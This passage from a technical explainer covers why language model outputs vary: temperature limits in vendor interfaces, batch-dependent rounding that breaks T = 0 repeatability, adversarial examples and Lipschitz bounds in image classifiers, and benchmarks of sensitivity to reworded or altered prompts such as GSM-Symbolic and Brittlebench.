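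OpenAI also restricts temperature. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not accept a temperature setting at medium or high reasoning effort. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message showing that GPT-5 mini allows only the default temperature of 1. A table compiled by users in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning is off.

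These restrictions make models harder to compare. Tufino and colleagues wanted to test GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models at T = 0.7 on 21 physics questions, with 30 runs per question. To set the temperature, they had to switch off GPT-5.2's reasoning, and it scored 73%, compared with 85–86% with reasoning on. Switching off reasoning therefore lowered the score by about 12 points, far more than changing the temperature within the usual range typically does.

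The same study provides limited evidence about Google's warning. Tufino and colleagues repeated the Gemini tests at T = 1 and found the same kinds of errors as at T = 0.7, although the gap in accuracy between the two models narrowed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% at T = 0.7, so the moderate reduction in temperature did not severely reduce its accuracy. However, the test used short multiple-choice questions, and loops are more likely in long answers and at temperatures closer to zero.

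Looping has also affected deployed models. In the Google developer forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user reports endless reasoning in 3–5% of requests when sending more than 100 at once. Some of these answers used up a 32,000-token limit. One user's report is weak evidence of the general rate, but Google lists less "execution loop spiraling" among the improvements in Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Google now suggests that developers who want more consistent output write explicit rules into the system instruction, the fixed text sent with every request. Such rules can make one answer much more likely than the others, but the sampler still draws at random. If an interface ignores the requested temperature instead of returning an error, a researcher who requests T = 0 may get answers sampled at the default temperature and mistake the sampler's randomness for a property of greedy decoding.

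### Why greedy decoding still gives different answers

Even an interface that applies T = 0 exactly may give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. There were 80 different texts among the 1,000-token answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two runs therefore had at most a 7.8% chance of producing identical text.

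The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,230 and rounds 1,238 up to 1,240. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders at ordinary computer precision and got 102 different totals.

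For language models, Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the order changes because graphics processors do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Software can avoid this with little loss of performance, and the calculations that produce a model's logits normally don't do it. When the researchers ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last digit.

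The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, changes from one run to the next. With many requests in a batch, each core of the processor can handle whole sums by itself. With only a few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives them to different cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, even though no information passes between the requests. The server would give the same output for exactly the same batch, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

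The resulting changes to the logits are tiny and alter the greedy token only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Coarse number formats make such ties more common. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used for language models, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits that differ by less than that may round to the same value. At T = 1, the same tiny changes to the logits would barely change either token's probability.

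In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. After that, the two versions had different contexts, so their logits differed by much more than rounding error. The answers split again at further near-ties, and the two versions became 80 over the remaining 897 tokens.

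As with random slips, a longer answer has more tokens at which it can diverge from a reference answer. If the chance of diverging at each token were one in a thousand, a run would match the reference for 100 tokens about 90% of the time, but for a 10,000-token chain of thought only about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models are therefore especially unlikely to repeat their text exactly, even if near-ties are rare.

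Small numerical differences can also affect whether the answer is right. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue the letter-pair problem five times with greedy decoding, they got two different texts. One reached the correct answer, while the other missed a case and gave a number that was too low. The student's five continuations of the same text all looped, so these differences are no substitute for sampling as a way to escape a loop.

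### Making T = 0 repeatable

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in which the order can change: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the network combines information from earlier tokens). For attention, standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of parts at other times. The new version fixes the size of the parts. If that size is 256, the 1,000 tokens are always divided into three parts of 256 and a remainder of 232.

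With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is strong evidence that the order of the sums caused the variation in that experiment, although it tested only one model and one prompt. Identical answers are guaranteed only for a fixed combination of hardware and software, since a different processor may round differently.

Making the system repeatable slowed it down. In a test with a smaller model and 1,000 requests, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55 and an improved one took 42. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the code, so the slowdown could shrink further.

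Exact repeatability also helped in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on answers it has sampled. The program that samples the answers and the program that trains the model usually compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one Thinking Machines experiment, performance collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. When both programs did identical calculations, training ran smoothly without a correction.

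On ordinary services, repeated runs at T = 0 can differ in their final answers as well as their wording. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in four versions, and ran every version five times at T = 0. Consistency was defined as (5 − a) / 5, where a is the number of times the final answer changed over the five runs. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.88, or 0.6 to 0.7 changes per five runs. If a counts changes from one run to the next, consecutive runs gave different answers about 15–18% of the time.

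Rounding probably accounts for only part of this. Akimitsu sent all the requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to various companies, and some of the models may have ignored the temperature setting. Different companies may also run the same model on different hardware. Akimitsu found that models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models' wrong answers varied more between runs. Longer chains of thought would produce this difference, as would an interface that always samples at its default temperature.

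## Why a small change to the input can flip a network's output

Rounding errors change an answer only when the top two options have almost equal scores, but a small change to the input can flip the answer even when one option scores far above the rest. This can happen even in a network that gets nearly all ordinary inputs right. Researchers discovered it in image classifiers, where the mathematics is simplest because every pixel can change by a tiny amount.

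### The discovery in image classifiers

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1, with one for each pixel and colour. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign an image x to some other class l. Finding it exactly is hard, so they had a computer minimise

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

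The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards class l, with c setting the balance between them. The method produced a hard-to-see change for every image tried, in every network studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all the altered images "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

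They also compared input changes found by search with random noise of about the same size, on small networks that read handwritten digits. Networks A and B had different layer sizes but learned from the same 30,000 images, while network C learned from 30,000 others. All three misread about 2% of unaltered test images.

| Change to the test images | Size | Errors, A | Errors, B | Errors, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
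| Found by searching on A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Found by searching on A, then enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Random noise had almost no effect. In another test, noise of size 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The enlarged changes also fooled network C, which shared no training images with A, so their effect can't depend only on quirks of one network. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie close to every point on the number line although a randomly chosen point is almost never rational. The analogy describes the puzzle but doesn't explain why networks would have such blind spots.

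### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In their best-known example, the classifier GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted every input value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

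Their explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are w and the change to the input is η, the score changes by w · η, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. The most damaging change of at most ε per value moves every value by the full ε, in the direction its weight makes harmful. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score then shifts by

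ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.01 and that each value changes by 1/255, one step of brightness:

| Direction of the changes | Calculation | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| All aligned with the weights | 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 | 5.9 |
| Up or down at random | √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 | typically 0.015 |

Each pixel shifts the score by the same tiny amount whether the changes are aligned or random. Aligned shifts add up, while random ones mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. If the score is the lead of "panda" over "gibbon" and starts at 5, the aligned change cuts the probability of "panda" from 99.3% to 29%, while the random change leaves it at 99.3%. Random noise would have to move each pixel value by about 388 steps to have the same typical effect as the aligned change,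 but pixel values span only 255 steps.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. The gradient, which gives the slope of the network's loss J with respect to each input value, can then take the place of the weights:

η = ε × sign(gradient of J)

This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs one gradient calculation instead of a long search. For a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, changing each pixel's brightness by 0.25, a quarter of the full range, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deeper network on all ten digits, the same size of change produced an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read the altered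 digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

A control experiment supports the distinction between aligned and random changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, and it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images. Training on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, reduced the error rate on them to 17.9%.

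One objection to the linear account concerns its main assumption, that a network is linear around a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict version of the assumption. But the effects of many small pixel changes can still add up as long as the slopes keep roughly the same sign over a short distance, and the method's success suggests that they often do.

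The other objection is that adding pixels can also increase the correct class's lead over the others. If a panda differs from a gibbon across the whole picture, the evidence for "panda" adds up over the pixels just as the effect of the perturbation does. High dimension alone therefore doesn't make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, propose instead that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes is tilted so that it passes close to the data.

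### Margin and Lipschitz constant

Two quantities make the comparison between lead and shift precise. The margin, M, is the winning score minus the runner-up's, the same gap between logits that determines how often a sampler picks the top token. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If z(x) is the list of scores for input x, then for every x and every change r

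‖z(x + r) − z(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares. The gap between two scores changes fastest when one falls as much as the other rises, and it then changes by √2 times the length of the change in scores. A change to the input can therefore flip the answer only if

‖r‖ ≥ M / (√2 × L)

A larger ratio of the margin M to the Lipschitz constant L better protects the answer against small input changes. Doubling every score doubles both M and L, so it adds no protection. Dividing the logits by a temperature also leaves the ratio unchanged.

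In the linear example, the score is already the gap between two classes, so the factor of √2 isn't needed. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector, which is 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9. With a margin of 5, the shortest change that can flip the answer has length 5 / 3.9, or 1.3. Moving all 150,528 values by one step of brightness gives a change of length 1.5, which is just enough.

The exact constant is hard to calculate for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit for each layer of AlexNet, and multiplying these gives an upper limit for the whole network. The eight limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. With a margin of 5, the formula guarantees only that no change shorter than about 0.000004 can flip the answer. The "ostrich" changes were about 2.5 long, more than half a million times that length.

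The guarantee is so weak because the product combines the worst case at every layer. Two layers might each stretch some direction tenfold, but together they stretch a direction a hundredfold only if the first layer's stretched output points in the direction that the second layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large limit therefore does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out nearby.

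### Predictive features that people do not see

The linear argument and the margin don't explain why training would give a network weights that are so easy to exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights respond to real patterns in the data that people don't notice.

They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

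E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds when an adversary picks the worst allowed change δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint texture has an average agreement of 0.3 with the label, and an invisible change to the input can shift its value by 0.5. An attacker can then lower the average to −0.2, so that the texture indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using this texture, because it rewards the use of any feature that helps predict the label.

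To test whether networks learn such non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might take a picture of a dog, add a small adversarial change that makes an existing network classify it as a cat, and label it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

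In one version, the false labels were random, so the visible content carried almost no information about them. In the other, every class had a fixed false label. If dogs were always labelled "cat", a network that learned from the visible content would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
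| Altered, random false label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed false label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The networks learned to recognise real cats from pictures of other things with invisible changes, so those changes carry information about real cats. The version with fixed labels is the stronger evidence because any visible information in its images counts against the right answer. In the version with random labels, a little visible information leaks into the images, as Gabriel Goh showed in a reply.

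This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar data will pick up many of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the images with fixed false labels. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Preetum Nakkiran replied with adversarial examples that don't fit the account. He searched for changes that fool one network but not others of the same design. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say their results don't rule out other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They got 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy with the original method, but only 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's kind of change, about what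 guessing would give.

Crawford and colleagues call changes of the second kind adversarial bugs and estimated how common they are in ordinary attacks. They trained four copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' output. If the copies' output barely changed, they counted the example as a bug. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 40% of successful attacks when each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The boundary between the two kinds is partly a matter of definition, but the smallest successful changes often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit features that several networks share.

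After small random edits (flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts), 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their false label, while 86% of those designed not to transfer went back to the correct one.

There is less agreement about what the non-robust features are. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many are not artefacts of the dataset but respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test of usefulness, that a feature should also help a network learn good general-purpose representations, and argues that non-robust features fail it. This narrows the sense in which these features are useful, but it doesn't contradict the finding that classifiers learn them and become vulnerable through them.

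### Blur, noise and weather

Nobody searches for the worst possible fog, so the linear argument might suggest that natural changes are as harmless as random noise. They often aren't, because they are larger and their effects on different pixels don't cancel as completely. For a linear score, the shift is

‖w‖ × ‖r‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the weights. The cosine is 1 for a perfectly aligned change and typically about 0.0026 for a random one with 150,528 values. A blur that changed each value by 20 steps of brightness with a cosine of only 0.05 would shift the score by 5.9, exactly as much as the perfectly aligned change of one step. Random noise of 20 steps would shift it by about 0.3.

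For years, the standard test of such changes was ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's test photographs. The corruptions include noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, misclassified 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for the older AlexNet. On corrupted images, it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on average.

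But the corruptions raised ResNet-50's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's (105% of AlexNet's increase). ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images only because it made fewer errors on clean ones. Some larger networks had smaller increases, such as ResNeXt-101, whose increase was 80% of AlexNet's.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured flips directly, using sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes slightly between frames. When the picture's size varied, the small network ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or between four and five times over 30 steps. Accuracy on corrupted images doesn't measure this instability, and some networks that did worse on those images changed their answers less often.

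ImageNet-C has since lost much of its value as a test of unfamiliar input. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that modern vision models are trained on web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models on 16 broad classes. The table gives the results for one large model before and after extra training on the distortions.

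| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The improvement shows that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, although the retrained model may have used cues that people wouldn't. People also found the images hard. In a laboratory test with 19 volunteers, the best model clearly beat the best person on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, and roughly matched the best person on the other three distortions. A drop in accuracy on distorted images therefore doesn't always mean that a network is brittle, because some distortions hide what anyone would need to see.

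Milder edits still affect general-purpose vision models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs use to classify the image or estimate depth. Liu and colleagues edited each image in nine ways, such as changing its contrast or compressing it, and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of all its edited versions. Frosted-glass blur reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4%. Average accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the radius can be used to identify likely drops in accuracy without the correct labels.

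### From pixels to tokens

Text can't be changed as gradually as the brightness of an image, because there is nothing in between one token and another. The network's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and swapping a token replaces the whole list. An edit to a prompt therefore has a minimum size, and an attacker can't nudge each number in the most harmful direction, because few of the possible lists correspond to real tokens.

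The attacker can still choose from about 10 million single-token swaps in a 200-token prompt if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Suppose the effects of the possible swaps at each position follow a bell curve centred on zero. The worst of the 50,000 swaps at a position would then be about 4.2 standard deviations from zero. If effects at different positions add up, the worst swaps at ten positions would together shift the score by 42 standard deviations, while ten random swaps would typically shift it by about 3.

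Searching thus multiplies the effect by about 13 here, compared with 388 in the image example. As with images, the effects of chosen changes add up while those of random changes partly cancel, but an attacker has fewer and coarser changes to combine in text. Gradients are also less reliable for such large changes, because the slope at one token's embedding may poorly predict the effect of switching to another token.

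An edit that leaves a prompt's meaning intact still changes the network's input by some minimum amount. A typing error can replace one familiar token with several fragments, and rewording an instruction replaces many tokens at once. Two prompts with the same meaning may therefore be far apart as inputs to the network.

### Liu and Chu's analysis of prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the idea of slope times distance inside language models. After each layer, a model has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the prompt, and it predicts the next token from the last position. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and π(y | h) the probability of the next token y. If g is the gradient of log π(y | h) at h₀, a first-order expansion, which treats the rest of the network as a straight line, gives

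log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The right-hand side can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ (approximately)

The gradient's length acts as a local Lipschitz constant for the log probability. If the length is 0.05 and two hidden states are 20 apart, the log probability can change by at most about 1, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to about 2.7.

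Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance between hidden states in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They used 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and put each question into 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question". In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose through the layers, as it did in all 11 models.

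They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier in which pictures of the same class move closer together over most of the network. They conclude that language models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them, and that this is why rewording a prompt changes the output.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but apparently didn't scale the language models' vectors. Two vectors 10 degrees apart are 1.7 apart if each has length 10, and 70 apart if each has length 400. If hidden states only get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even though the model represents the prompts as no less similar.

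For a given pair of prompts, the difference in the final log probability is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from. A larger bound at a later layer is therefore a looser limit on that same difference, and does not mean that sensitivity builds up through the layers.

A more basic problem is that the first-order expansion is accurate only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and the correct one leads by 5 logits, giving it a probability of 99.3%. The slope of the log probability at that point is only 0.0067 per logit. If a rewording moves the lead from 5 to −5, the first-order formula gives a drop of 0.067 in the log probability, but the actual drop is 5, about 75 times as much. Multiplying slope by distance gives a true upper limit only if the slope is the steepest anywhere between the two hidden states, but Liu and Chu use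 the slope at the starting point. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

To test whether the distance between hidden states causes the sensitivity to wording, researchers ran a prompt through the model, replaced its hidden state at one layer with that of a reworded prompt, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on one of the tests, the log probability of the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 between two wordings before the replacement, a factor of 12 in probability.

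| Where they replaced the hidden state | Remaining difference in log probability |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 |

The difference shrank in every model, and it shrank more when the copy was made at a deeper layer. This is good evidence that the effect of the wording passes through these hidden states. It doesn't show that the distance between the states is what matters. Copying part of one computation into another usually makes the results more alike, and a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the two computations can diverge again.

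Liu and Chu's comparison of edits relies less on the expansion. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. This fits the idea that an edit has a larger effect when it disturbs more tokens. Liu and Chu report in the main text that shifting the positions of tokens moves the hidden state further than replacing single words, but they report the opposite in the appendix.

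Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also switched between right and wrong answers more often when the template changed. But each family has only two or three models of different sizes, so this supports the theory only slightly.

They also found that in all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. However, some templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, which affects how likely the model is to give a letter at all. A template that raised the logits of all four letters by 5 would account for a lot of variation without changing which letter the model chose.

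## How language models respond to reworded and altered prompts

Researchers have mostly tested six kinds of change to a prompt, and the table gives an example of each.

| Change | Original prompt | Altered prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | "Question: What is the capital of Peru? Answer:" | "QUESTION – What is the capital of Peru? ANSWER –" | Lima |
| Typing errors | "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" | "Whcih planet is closset to the Sun?" | Mercury |
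| Paraphrase | "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" | "*Middlemarch* is the work of which author?" | George Eliot |
| Order of options | "Which is a mammal? A. Shark B. Dolphin" | "Which is a mammal? A. Dolphin B. Shark" | Dolphin (B, then A) |
| Irrelevant addition | "Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have?" | The same question, with a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 |
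| Changed numbers | "A call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes, then $0.50 a minute. What does an hour cost?" | The same question with prices of $0.70 and $0.40 | $31, then $27 |

Of these alterations, only changing the numbers affects the correct answer, and even then the method stays the same. Prompts that an attacker has optimised against a model can do more damage than any of them.

### Early findings on formatting and paraphrase

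Sadrieh (2026) reviews the early work in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The largest accuracy gap between equivalent formats was 76 percentage points, though typical gaps were smaller. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues studied paraphrases across 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. The choice of paraphrase affected both the models' scores and which model scored highest. Other studies found that the order of the options can change multiple-choice scores.

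In his own tests on four models, Sadrieh found that one wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the combination of wording and example. A wording can help on one example and hurt on another, and these changes can cancel out in the average, as they can with temperature. Searching for the best prompt may therefore raise the average but still leave many individual answers dependent on the wording.

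### Changed numbers

The kiwi and telephone questions are based on examples in *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 questions from the GSM8K mathematics set into templates and filled each one with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the test. They used greedy decoding, so the sampler did not cause the differences in scores between versions.

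Scores varied between versions of the test, by about 15 points for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also scored higher on the original questions than on the variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesised that language models copy solution steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

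ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* disputes this interpretation on statistical grounds. Phi-3.5-mini solved 82% of the variants on average. If it had an 82% chance of solving each question, the best and worst of 50 tests would differ by about 17 points by chance alone, so a 15-point range is unsurprising.

The range is still evidence that the model is sensitive to the numbers, because otherwise it would solve the same questions in every version and its score would never change. By a rough calculation, a 15-point range means that, given two versions of the same question, the model got one right and the other wrong about 22% of the time. But arithmetic errors could cause this even if the model always chose the right steps.

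The analysis on ICLR Blogposts also tested whether each model's score changed significantly on the variants. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Since the original score is based on only 100 questions, this test would miss a drop of a few points. When the analysis combined the results of seven models from different families, it found weak evidence of a general decline.

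Larger numbers may explain part of that decline. In one template, the original question involved 62 toys, but the variants used totals between 100 and 500. According to the analysis, the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop of 4.5 points. The model's measured drop over all the templates was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated effect was only 0.8 points.

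Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the variants as a whole contain larger numbers than the original questions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models with a better-suited statistical test, which accounts for each variant sharing a template with an original question. Eight models' scores changed significantly, before any correction for the number of tests. Four of these changes were no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers.

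Długosz and colleagues also asked these eight models to write a short program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The size of the numbers then had no significant effect. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, left them with no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. Changing the numbers therefore affects some small models, but much of the effect may come from weak arithmetic.

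### Irrelevant clauses

The results for irrelevant clauses were less vulnerable to the statistical objections. Every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did significantly worse when a question contained a remark that didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. On the kiwi question, both OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

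*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the added clauses were really irrelevant. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, did not release the questions with added clauses, so the replication used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 rejected any that a reasonable solver might use in the calculation. Only 117 passed. One accepted clause offered a discount on orders of 50 or more in a question about a smaller order. A rejected clause said that a player's three-point shots had later turned out to be worth two points.

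With all the clauses included, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed, the drop was 0 to 2 points and not statistically significant for any model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that models reasonably treat a detail as relevant if someone has mentioned it.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, but a language model did the filtering, so it may have removed the clauses that mislead language models. One rejected clause gave last month's sale price, which many people would ignore. A second language model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so there was little agreement on what counts as irrelevant, although the drops were still insignificant with its selection. Human judges would improve the test, as would a larger sample, since 117 questions are too few to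 rule out a drop of a few points.

### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues first released in March 2026 and revised in October, is broader. It takes existing tests and applies four groups of edits that should not affect the answer:

- Word-level edits add typing errors or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "the".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
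- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the words, the sentence structure or both.

The researchers used a language model to check whether 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level edits had kept their meaning. It flagged only five as having lost essential information, and its results matched human experts' judgments 94% of the time. But some of the edits are severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, far more than in most people's writing.

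The table shows each model's average score on six multiple-choice tests and how many percentage points it lost under the most harmful edit in each group.

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
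| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score, while paraphrases had little effect on any model except GPT-5. This fits Liu and Chu's finding that typing errors usually shift a model's hidden states further than synonyms do. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have made some questions easier by using more standard language, and both Llama 3.1 models scored higher on the paraphrased questions.

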